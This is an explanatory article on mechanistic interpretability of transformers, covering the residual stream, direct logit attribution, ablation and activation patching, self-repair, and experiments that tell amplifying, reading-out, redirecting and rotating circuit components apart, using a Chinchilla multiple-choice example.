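# Functional roles of transformer circuits: amplifying, reading out and rotating representations

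## What is a transformer circuit, and what does it mean to give it a role?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network's internal parts produce those scores. When they find a subset of parts and connections that seems responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right letter in a multiple-choice test, they call it a circuit. Giving the circuit a role means stating what those parts do, for instance whether they determine the letter or only copy one that other parts determined earlier.

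In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice exam questions. A prompt of this form asks when, according to Marx, religion would disappear, and offers four options: (A) when church attendance dropped below 15%, (B) when people believed more in science, (C) when a socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology, (D) when moral individualism took hold. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the correct next token is the letter C.

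### The state as a running sum

At each token position the model carries a long vector of numbers from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream, and most later work on circuits builds on their description. The value of the stream at one position and one layer is the state. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which copy transformed information from earlier positions to the current one, and one MLP layer, which transforms the state at its own position without access to the others. For a single position the update is

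$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i a_{\ell,i} + m_\ell ,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer, which reads the state after the heads have added theirs. Applying the formula over and over, down to the embedding $x_0$, gives the final state as one long sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_i a_{\ell,i} + m_\ell \Big).$$

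Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so at the opening bracket, where the model must produce its letter, the final state is the sum of the embedding and 5,200 other vectors, one from each head and each MLP layer. The residual stream does no computing. Whatever a component writes to it stays there until a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that cancel earlier writes.

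They worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they acknowledged that this was a large gap, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The additive form also holds in full models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same update with MLP layers included. But the additive form requires a single stream. The design in *mHC* (2025) keeps several parallel streams and mixes them with learned matrices between layers, so a component's output no longer reaches the end unchanged. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly to such models.

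### Inside a head, and inside an MLP layer

A head's work splits into two halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") sets what it writes from them. Leaving out a constant scaling, a head at position $t$ computes

$$a_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j , \qquad A_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big( x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \big).$$

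The matrix $W_{QK}$ compares the state at the current position (the query side) with the state at each earlier position (the key side). The softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then transforms the state at every position with $W_{OV}$ and computes the weighted sum of the results.

Suppose a head at the opening bracket puts nearly all its attention weight on the token "C" in the list of options, and its OV circuit copies letters. The head will then write a vector that favours C. With a different query, it would copy A instead, using the same OV circuit. If the OV circuit were different, the head would still attend to "C" but write something else. Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to justify analysing where a head attends separately from what it writes. They imagined running the model once to record all the attention weights, then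 running it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLP layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

A head's output can also change where a later head attends, by entering its queries or keys, or what information that head carries, by entering its values. In the toy models, some heads continued a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying the token that came after it. They could do this only because a head in the layer below had written the identity of the preceding token into each position. Inspecting the upper head alone would not have revealed the lower head's role.

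MLP layers are less transparent than attention heads. An MLP layer multiplies the state by a matrix, passes each resulting number (called a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the vector it adds to the state. Because of the nonlinear step, we can't trace a contribution backwards through the layer by multiplying matrices, as we can through a head with frozen attention.

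### From the state to a logit

After the last layer the model rescales the final state to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. The result is one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a softmax over the logits gives probabilities. Write $u_C$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to the letter C, and $s$ for the normalisation factor, which in Chinchilla is the root mean square of the entries of the final state. Then

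$$\text{logit}_C = \frac{1}{s}\, u_C \cdot x_L = \frac{1}{s} \Big( u_C \cdot x_0 + \sum_{c} u_C \cdot c \Big),$$

with $c$ running over the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Each component therefore has its own share of the logit, $u_C \cdot c / s$, and a researcher can compute every share from a single run of the model. The name for this is direct logit attribution. Lieberum and colleagues applied it to Chinchilla, subtracting from each share the component's average over the four letters, so that a component which raises A, B, C and D alike counts for nothing. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of all the positive contributions to the correct letter.

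The shares add up exactly only for a fixed $s$, and $s$ depends on the whole final state. If a component vanishes, the state usually shrinks a little, $s$ shrinks with it, and every other component's share grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the exact change for a head in the last layer with nothing after it to respond:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big( \frac{s}{s'} - 1 \Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{share},$$

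where $s'$ is the factor after the removal. Put in some invented numbers: a logit of 15, a head whose share is 0.5, and a ratio $s/s'$ of 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of what the head's share would suggest.

How much the frozen factor matters in practice seems to depend on the model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each head's output from the final state of GPT-2 Small and let the normalisation recompute. Attribution with a frozen factor missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. After they fine-tuned the normalisation out of the model, the error was zero, as the algebra requires. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching any one component of Chinchilla barely moved the final factor, though they warned that this might fail for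 components in the last few layers. A single head is a much larger part of the sum in GPT-2 Small, which has only 144 heads, and this may fully explain the difference. Comparing two options also reduces the error. If C leads A by 2 logits, the same 2% rescaling widens the gap by only 0.04, and it cannot change which letter leads because it multiplies all of Chinchilla's logits by the same number.

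### Ablation and patching

Attribution tallies what each component contributed to a run that has already happened. To find out what a component causes, researchers change the run. The blunter method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text, then measures how far the right answer's score drops. The replacement must apply to the component's own term in the sum. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's combined output, where all the heads are already mixed. The code's ranking of heads was almost uncorrelated with the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five.

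Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which would go as follows for the Marx question.

1. Write a second prompt with the same options in a different order, so that the socialist revolution stands at A. Run the model on it and save the output of one head at the final position.
2. Run the original prompt and note the gap between the logits for C and A.
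3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the model carry on from there.
4. Measure how far the gap has moved towards A.

The two prompts share a topic, format and wording, so the patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. A head that detects the multiple-choice format would have the same output on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect, even though ablating it could severely damage the model's performance.

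In the third step, every later component receives the altered state and may react to it. The experimenter therefore measures the total effect, which combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effect through later components. To measure the direct effect alone, one changes the head's term in the final state and leaves all later components as they were. The total and direct effects can differ widely. In Chinchilla, one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came almost entirely through other heads. It moved information from the text of the correct option to the final position, where later heads used it in their queries. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain.

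When a component is removed, later components can also compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same for single heads across several families of models. They give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit, though removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalisation factor and the rest from later components, and the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

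### Location, content and role

A large effect is better evidence, but we need to specify which claim it supports. Three claims are often made together. The claim about location is that a component matters for the behaviour. The claim about content is that its output carries some particular information. For the Marx question, this could be "C", "the third option" or "socialist revolution", which all refer to the same answer in that prompt but would not if the options were reordered or relabelled. The claim about role concerns what the component does with the information. Philosophers have long drawn a related distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries information, and its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers blur the two when they use "feature"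 for both. It adds that heads and neurons often don't correspond to functional roles, so a role may belong to a group of heads or to part of a single head.

If ablating a head at the opening bracket reduces the model's accuracy to chance, the head may have fetched the letter C from the list of options, or it may have supplied the query that another head used to find the right line. Perhaps C was already slightly ahead and the head widened the lead, or perhaps the head carried no information about Marx and only signaled that a letter should come next. Later layers may even rely on the head's output as a sort of constant, so that zeroing it pushed the state into a region that never occurred in training. The drop in accuracy would be the same in all of these cases, so it shows that the head matters on those prompts and under that kind of ablation, but not what information the head carries or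 what role it plays.

Huang's ablation experiment gives solid evidence of which heads affect a task, but not of what they compute. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. On examples not used to select the heads, removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. A drop of 0.41 leaves the word with about two thirds of its former probability. It was doubtful that the heads served this task in particular, because the evidence that removing them hurt it more than an unrelated arithmetic task was weak in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Huang declines to say that the heads compute the continuation, and places "mechanistic role" two levels of evidence above what the ablations had shown.

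Patching with well-chosen prompts can identify a component's content, the information it carries, because the experimenter decides what differs between the two runs. Training a classifier to detect the answer in the state is a weaker test. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress that information can be decodable at some layer without the model's output depending on it there. A component's role can remain unknown even when its location and content are both known. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that illustrate this. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and boosts its signal. Ordinary patching of whole components gives the same result for both, so telling them apart requires intervening on the connections between components.

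Published work does not always keep to these limits. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. The papers often reported measures such as ablation effects in place of those assumptions. Lin and Liu deliberately selected the ten, so the audit is weak evidence of exact rates, but the results were similar in a second audit of thirty papers.

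A component amplifies if it enlarges the part of the state that already favours C and leaves C the most favoured answer. It reads out if it fetches an option represented elsewhere and writes it where it affects the output. It redirects if it changes which position a reading head attends to, and so which letter that head fetches. It rotates if it turns the state, within the few directions that separate the four answers, so that the state favours another letter or suits a different reader. A component can only add a vector to the stream, so it must rotate the state by addition. Determining whether a given addition turned the state or only lengthened it requires measuring angles as well as sizes.

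## How do amplifying, reading out and rotating differ?

Amplifying, reading out and rotating are all changes to the state, defined relative to a task subspace, the few directions in the state that separate the possible answers. Nearly any vector that a component adds to the state changes both the state's length and direction, so we learn almost nothing from the claim that a head "rotates the state" unless we know the task subspace.

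### The task subspace

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, take the unembedding rows of a task's labels and use the space they span. For a question with two answers, A and B, let $U$ be the matrix with $u_A$ and $u_B$ as its columns. The projection onto the subspace is

$$P = U (U^\top U)^{-1} U^\top ,$$

where the inverse corrects for unembedding rows that are not at right angles to each other. Every state $x$ then splits into a task part $p = Px$ and a remainder $r = x - p$. The remainder has no share in either logit, because $u_A \cdot r$ and $u_B \cdot r$ are both zero. But it still counts towards the length of the state, and so it affects both logits through normalisation.

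The span includes a direction that raises A and B together, which doesn't help choose between them. Dropping it leaves only differences such as $u_A - u_B$, much as Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average over the four letters. This leaves three dimensions for four letters and one for two answers. In one dimension, a vector can grow, shrink or reverse, but it can't turn gradually. Rotating the state between two answers therefore requires a second direction, and anyone who claims that a circuit does this should specify that direction.

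A subspace built from unembedding rows fits the last layers best. Earlier in the model, an answer may sit in directions that the unembedding doesn't read and that later layers translate. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, handle this with the Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with an average linear approximation, a matrix $J_\ell$. Carrying the unembedding row $u_A$ for answer A back through this matrix gives $v_A = J_\ell^\top u_A$, which is, to first order, the direction at layer $\ell$ that most raises A's logit. They tested such vectors halfway through 19 language models, adding one as long as a typical state. In 18 of the models, the chosen word ranked first among 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time. In the remaining model it ranked first only 52% of the time, but 98.7% of the time when the vector was added at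 a later layer.

### The roles as formulas

A component adds a vector $c$, so the state becomes $x' = x + c$ and the task part becomes $p' = p + Pc$. In their pure forms the roles are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{amplify:} \quad & Pc = (k-1)\,p, \qquad k > 1,\\
\text{rotate:} \quad & Pc = (R - I)\,p,\\
\text{read out:} \quad & Pc = P \sum_{j<t} A_{tj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,
\end{aligned}$$

where $R$ is a rotation within the subspace, $I$ is the identity matrix and $t$ is the current position. Amplifying multiplies the task part by $k$ and keeps its direction. Rotating keeps its length and changes its direction, until another answer leads or until a later component that had ignored the vector starts to pick it up. The formula for reading out is written for a head, which fetches its material from the states at earlier positions. It does not contain $p$ at all, whereas the other two are functions of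 $p$ and nothing else.

Redirecting doesn't fit this scheme, because a redirecting component may add nothing to the task subspace ($Pc = 0$) and act only by changing the attention weights $A_{tj}$ of a later head.

Real components usually change both the length and the direction of $p$. A researcher can measure these changes by computing the ratio of the lengths of $p'$ and $p$ and the angle between them. Amplifying in the usual, looser sense requires only that the leading answer stays ahead and that its lead grows after normalisation, so $p$ can also turn somewhat towards that answer.

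### A worked example

For example, a state might have three coordinates, (2, 1, 2). The first favours answer A, the second favours answer B, and the third holds something unrelated, such as the question's topic. The unembedding rows of A and B point along the first two coordinates. Normalising divides the state by its length, 3. (Many models divide by the root mean square instead, which changes the result only by a constant factor.) The gap between A and B is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

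| Change | Vector added | New state | Gap after normalisation | Turn of the whole state | Turn within the A–B plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double everything | (2, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 4) | 0.33 | 0° | 0° |
| Double A and B only | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 2) | 0.41 | 18° | 0° |
| Turn within the A–B plane | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | −0.33 | 27° | 37° |
| Fetch B from elsewhere | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 4, 2) | −0.41 | 35° | 37° |

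Doubling every coordinate doubles A's lead but also doubles the length, so normalisation cancels the change. If only the A and B coordinates double, the lead still doubles but the length grows only from 3 to 4.9, so the lead is amplified even after normalisation. Rotating the state within the A–B plane swaps those two coordinates and flips the answer. A head that fetches B and adds (0, 3, 0) also flips it.

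Amplification turned the whole state by 18 degrees, even though nothing turned within the A–B plane. The original state stands at 42 degrees to that plane and the amplified one at 24, so the state simply tilted towards the plane. In *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic*, Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026) give a general formula for the angle $\alpha$ by which an added vector turns a normalised state:

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{1 + \omega\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + 2\omega\cos\varphi + \omega^2}} .$$

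Here $\omega$ is the length of the added vector relative to the state, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. In the amplification example, $\omega$ and $\cos\varphi$ both happen to equal 0.745, which gives $\cos\alpha = 0.953$, or the 18 degrees in the table. By this standard, any component rotates the state unless its output lies exactly along the state, so "rotating" no longer distinguishes one role from the others. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by separating alignment with the task subspace from rotation within it. They also base scores for attention heads on this distinction.

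### Where the added vector came from

The turn within the plane and the fetched B both rotate the A–B part by 37 degrees, because (2, 4) is (1, 2) doubled. A rotation followed by an amplification would therefore end at the same state that the head reached in one step. Someone who saw only the states before and after could not tell whether the head had copied B from the list of options without using the existing preference for A, or an MLP layer had computed (0, 3, 0) from that preference.

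The two would give different results on other inputs. Suppose the state had been (1, 2, 2), which already favours B. A component that turns the A–B part by 37 degrees would take it to (−0.4, 2.2, 2). A head that fetches B would add (0, 3, 0) as before, giving (1, 5, 2). A single before-and-after pair can't identify a component's role, because a role is a rule that holds over many states and many rules fit any one pair.

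The same ambiguity affects amplification. If a head fetches A from elsewhere and adds (2, 0, 0) to the original state, the result is (4, 1, 2), with a gap of 0.65, which looks like strong amplification. But on the state (1, 2, 2), the same head would give (3, 2, 2) and put A ahead of B, whereas a true amplifier would have extended B's lead.

What counts as "elsewhere" also depends on the subspace. In the example, the third coordinate was unrelated to the answer only by assumption. Suppose instead that it held the answer B in a form that the unembedding does not read, and that an MLP layer used it to add (0, 3, 0). This would be a readout relative to the A–B plane, even though nothing moved between positions. If the subspace included the third coordinate too, the same change could be part of a rotation.

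### How normalisation changes what counts as amplifying

In the raw state, doubling everything would count as amplification, since A's lead goes from 1 to 2. After normalisation, amplification depends on the task part's share of the state's length. A component can therefore amplify without writing to the task subspace. If it cancels half of the unrelated coordinate, the state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the normalised gap is 0.41, the same as after doubling A and B, because (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) point in the same direction.

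Amplification alone can also widen the gap only so far. However large $k$ becomes, the gap in this example can't exceed $(2-1)/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, the value it would have if the unrelated coordinate were zero. To widen the gap further, a component has to rotate the task part towards A.

The same reasoning applies to the heads and MLP layers before the output, since they also read a normalised state. Murphy and Brostow say of their own interventions that a push changes the direction of the vector that later layers read but does not lengthen it.

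Lengthening the remainder has the opposite effect. Adding (0, 0, 3) to the original state gives (2, 1, 5), and the gap falls to 0.18. Some neurons in real models have a similar effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have unusually large output weights but barely affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, whose state has 768 dimensions, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. Their output lengthens the state, so normalisation shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens.

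To test this explanation, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation factor respond and once holding it fixed. The results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons, and for some of those, holding the factor fixed left only a small fraction of the effect. Baroni and colleagues later ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, and the loss did not change. Fine-tuning alone may explain some of that, because the effect also shrank in a model they fine-tuned with normalisation in place.

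Direct logit attribution with a frozen factor would give these neurons a share close to zero. It would give a similarly small share to a component that cancelled their output, even though that component would amplify the lead of whichever answer had the highest logit.

### Three things called rotation

So far, rotation has meant turning one state while the vectors that read it stay fixed. One of the word's two other uses in this literature is for a turn in the difference between two group averages. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the true-minus-false direction under honest and lying instructions. Neither kind of rotation implies the other. Adding the same vector to every state generally turns the states but doesn't change the difference between the averages. Lengthening the states of one group can turn the difference without turning any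 state.

The other meaning of rotation is a change of coordinates, which alters the numbers in the state but not the computation. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* for full transformers with MLP layers and normalisation. Let $Q$ be any rotation or reflection matrix.

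1. Apply $Q$ to the embeddings and to the output of every head and MLP layer, so that the stream carries $Qx$ in place of $x$.
2. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads the stream, including the unembedding, with $WQ^\top$. Since $Q^\top Q = I$, each reader receives $WQ^\top Qx = Wx$, the same numbers as before.

The nonlinear functions inside heads and MLP layers do not interfere with the rotation. As described in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), $Q$ cancels before the nonlinear step and the output matrix restores it afterwards. If a block computes $F(x)$, the new stream is $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, and the same argument applies to the next block.

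In the worked example, a change of coordinates could rotate the A–B plane by 90 degrees. The state (2, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 2, 2). The unembedding row of A moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and that of B from (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0). After normalisation, A's logit is still 2/3 and B's is still 1/3. Anyone who still read the first coordinate as support for A would wrongly conclude that the state now lowers A's logit.

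Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured how misleading raw coordinates can be by applying a full random rotation to states from the middle of a small Qwen model. The summed squared distance between the original and rotated coordinates was about 700,000, but similarity scores built from inner products between states showed no difference within numerical precision.

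Normalisation is the one obstacle, because it acts on the state between the writing and the reading. Plain RMSNorm only divides the state by its root mean square. Rotation doesn't change the state's length, so the result is the same whether one rotates before or after dividing. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. Both usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain as well. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into the matrices that read from it, which makes the equivalence exact. Han notes that if the gains stay in place, the equivalence is only approximate, with an error that depends on how much the gains vary. Anyone measuring angles to unembedding rows should fold the gains in first.

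Normalisation also makes those angles meaningful. Murphy and Brostow show that, if components read and wrote the stream linearly with no normalisation, one could re-express it with any invertible matrix, including one that stretches or shears it. The logits would stay the same, but the angle between two directions could take almost any value. RMSNorm allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which preserve every angle, so a turn of 37 degrees is a property of the model and doesn't depend on how someone chose to describe it.

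Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with single coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on the same equivalence to run models with 4-bit numbers.

Two models can also differ by a change of coordinates, at least roughly. Murphy and Brostow fitted a single rotation between the word directions of two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. They compared each transferred vector's side effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers the rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map of any kind. No component of either model performs this rotation.

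## Which experiments can tell the roles apart?

A role is a rule over many states, so researchers test for a role by changing a component's output, or the states it reads, and checking whether the rule still holds. The table lists seven interventions on a component that matters for answering a multiple-choice question, along with the result expected from each role in its pure form.

| Intervention | If it amplifies | If it reads out | If it redirects | If it rotates | Evidence against a role |
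|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the output from 0 to 2 times normal | The same answer leads at every setting | Support for the fetched option grows in proportion | The effect levels off, and disappears with later attention frozen | One answer leads at 0, another at 1 | A change of leader rules out amplifying |
| Switch the earlier preference and let the component recompute | Its output switches too | Its output stays the same, with attention frozen | Any effect runs through a later head's attention | It turns the new preference by the same angle | Unchanged support for the old answer rules out amplifying |
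| Swap only the attention pattern, or only the values | Only the values matter | The pattern selects the option and the values supply it | Only the later reader's pattern matters | Only the values matter | An effect that survives with the reader's pattern fixed rules out pure redirecting |
| Patch the output inside the task subspace, then outside it | The inside part has the effect | The inside part has the effect | The outside part has the effect | The inside part has the effect | No direct effect from the inside part rules out all but redirecting |
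| Reorder labels and contents separately | The output carries a label | The output carries a label | The output usually carries a position or a content | The output carries a label | Transfer of a position alone rules out a direct push towards a letter |
| Ablate, scoring valid labels and the right label | The right label still leads | The right label loses support, the valid labels keep their total | Same as reading out | The earlier preference returns | A fall in the valid labels alone means the component does not choose |
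| Inject a saved output into a prompt without the task | The saved answer rises | The saved answer rises | Nothing happens without options to attend to | The state shifts by the saved vector | A rise in the letter with no options present rules out pure redirecting |

### Changing a component's strength or its input

Scaling a component's strength is the easiest of these experiments to run, but its results are the easiest to misread. In the worked example, the component that doubles the A and B coordinates raises A's normalised lead from 0.33 to 0.41. At twice its normal strength, it raises the lead only to 0.43, and amplification alone can't push it above 0.45. The head that fetches A by adding (2, 0, 0) gives a lead of 0.65, or 0.78 at twice its normal strength. In both cases A stays ahead and its lead grows with the component's strength, so the shape of the curve doesn't identify the role,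 but a lead above 0.45 rules out pure amplification. A head that fetches B is easier to recognise because A loses its lead once the head reaches a third of its normal strength.

A redirecting component works through the softmax of a later head, which limits the effect of strengthening the component. Suppose it adds 2 to the difference between that head's attention scores for two options, and nothing else separates them. The favoured option then gets 88% of the attention. Removing the component lowers this share to 50%, but doubling the component's contribution raises it only to 98%.

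Switching the earlier preference comes closest to separating all four roles. The experimenter changes the state just before the component so that it favours B, for instance by patching in the task part from another prompt, and lets the component recompute its output. An amplifier must now support B. A reading head should keep fetching what it fetched before, provided the experimenter freezes its attention pattern. Otherwise, a head whose query depends on the current preference will attend to B's line instead and will seem to amplify, although it is reading out a choice computed by other components.

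### Attention, values and labels

Swapping attention patterns and values between the original Marx prompt and the reordered one, which has the socialist revolution at A, can test whether a head selects by attention. If it does, it attends to "C" in the original prompt and to "A" in the reordered one, and the values at those two letters are much the same in both. Giving it the reordered pattern with the original values should then move the answer to A, while giving it the original pattern with the reordered values should do almost nothing. But the head might instead attend evenly to all four lines, after an earlier component has strengthened the letter on the correct line. In that case, only swapping the values would move the answer.

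The same intervention can test a suspected redirector. The experimenter patches the component while holding the later head's attention pattern at its original value. If the component only redirects that head's attention, the patch's effect should vanish. If part of the effect remains, the component also does something else.

If the letters always run from A to D, reordering the options can't show whether a component's output carries a letter or a position, because C is always on the third line. To separate the two, the recipient prompt can label its lines D, C, B, A from top to bottom and put the revolution on the last line, so that the correct answer is A. The experiment then patches in a component's output from the original prompt, where the revolution was C on the third line. The model should answer C if the output carries the letter, B if it carries the position, and A if it carries the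 content. An answer of D would suggest that the patch simply damaged the model's processing. A component that carries a position can't favour a letter by itself, so something later in the model must convert the position into a letter.

Patching inside the task subspace and then in its complement shows whether a component pushes on the answer directly. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole, so experimenters can check the sum of the two effects against the effect of a full patch. An effect from the complement alone doesn't show that the component redirects the representation, because patching the complement also changes the length of the state, and later layers may translate the patched part into the answer.

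### Two scores, injected outputs and control heads

Ablating a head can lower the right answer's probability for at least two reasons. The head may help choose the answer, or it may help produce an answer letter of any kind. Measuring both the total probability on the answer letters and the right answer's share of that total separates these explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answering a multiple-choice question puts 96% of its probability on the four letters together and 72% on C, the right answer. Ablating one head leaves 95% on the letters but only 24% on C. C's share of the total has fallen to about a quarter, which is chance, so that head affects the choice. Ablating a different head leaves 40% on the letters and 30% on C. C's share is still three quarters, so that head helps produce a letter of any kind. The probability of C alone would not distinguish the two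 heads, because it drops by a similar amount in both cases.

Injecting a component's saved output into an unrelated prompt shows whether that vector is enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't separate amplifying from reading out. An amplifier's output on a prompt that favours C already favours C, so it will raise C in any prompt. Running the component on a prompt where no option leads is more informative, because an amplifier then has nothing to enlarge. For a suspected redirector, it is useful to inject the output into two kinds of prompt. It should have no effect in a prompt with no options, but in a prompt that lists options without a question, it should make the reading head fetch a particular line.

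All of these effects need a baseline from random control heads. The controls should come from the same layers as the chosen heads and have outputs of similar length, because heads in late layers tend to have larger direct effects and removing a head with a long output vector disturbs the state more. The best five of several hundred heads will look good on the prompts used to select them, which is why Huang scored the chosen heads on other examples.

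### When later components respond

Ablation can make a reading head look like an amplifier. If other heads retrieve the same letter after the reading head is ablated, C still leads but by a smaller margin, as it would if an amplifier were ablated.

McGrath and colleagues measured the size of this response in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the top answer would have lost. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup" heads and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained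 without dropout, so the response doesn't require it.

Part of the response was the Hydra effect itself, in which a later attention layer increased its own contribution. The rest came from MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit and now lowered it less. This second mechanism requires no backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The MLP layer here does the reverse of amplifying, since it shrinks the part of the state that favours the leading answer.

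Rushing and Nanda traced this erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so there is no fixed set of compensating neurons to switch off before an experiment.

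The choice of ablation method affects the self-repair that comes from normalisation. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, replacing its output with zeros shrank the normalisation factor every time, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text shrank the factor on 91% of the tokens. For some heads, zeroing a helpful output raised the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation factor during the ablation or replacing the output with something other than zeros.

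It is still unclear why the repair happens. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that many heads can do the same job, but do it only when the state shows that the job still needs doing. In GPT-2 Medium, when they fed one head's output back into the state that the head reads, the head contributed less to the answer. But they note that heads that perform very basic operations, such as copying the previous token's identity, don't seem to have backups.

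A later paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar response in ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, what a layer added to the residual stream tended to point partly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

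Patrawala and colleagues then ran a scaling test on whole layers. As they increased one layer's output from its normal strength to double, the next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly. When they removed the output, the next layer could write in the missing direction. The opposition varied among the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, which together held a little over 15% of its variance. The next layer cancelled an increase almost completely in some of these directions and added about half as much again in others.

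This is a serious problem for scaling tests, because a component can enlarge C's lead where it writes and the next layer can undo the gain before it reaches the output. Patrawala and colleagues didn't scale single heads, whose smaller outputs may trigger a weaker response from later layers. Still, the safe procedure is to measure the task part of the state both immediately after the component and at the end, and to repeat the run with later components frozen. An effect that appears only when later components can respond comes from the pathway, not from the component alone.

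### The dispute over subspace patching

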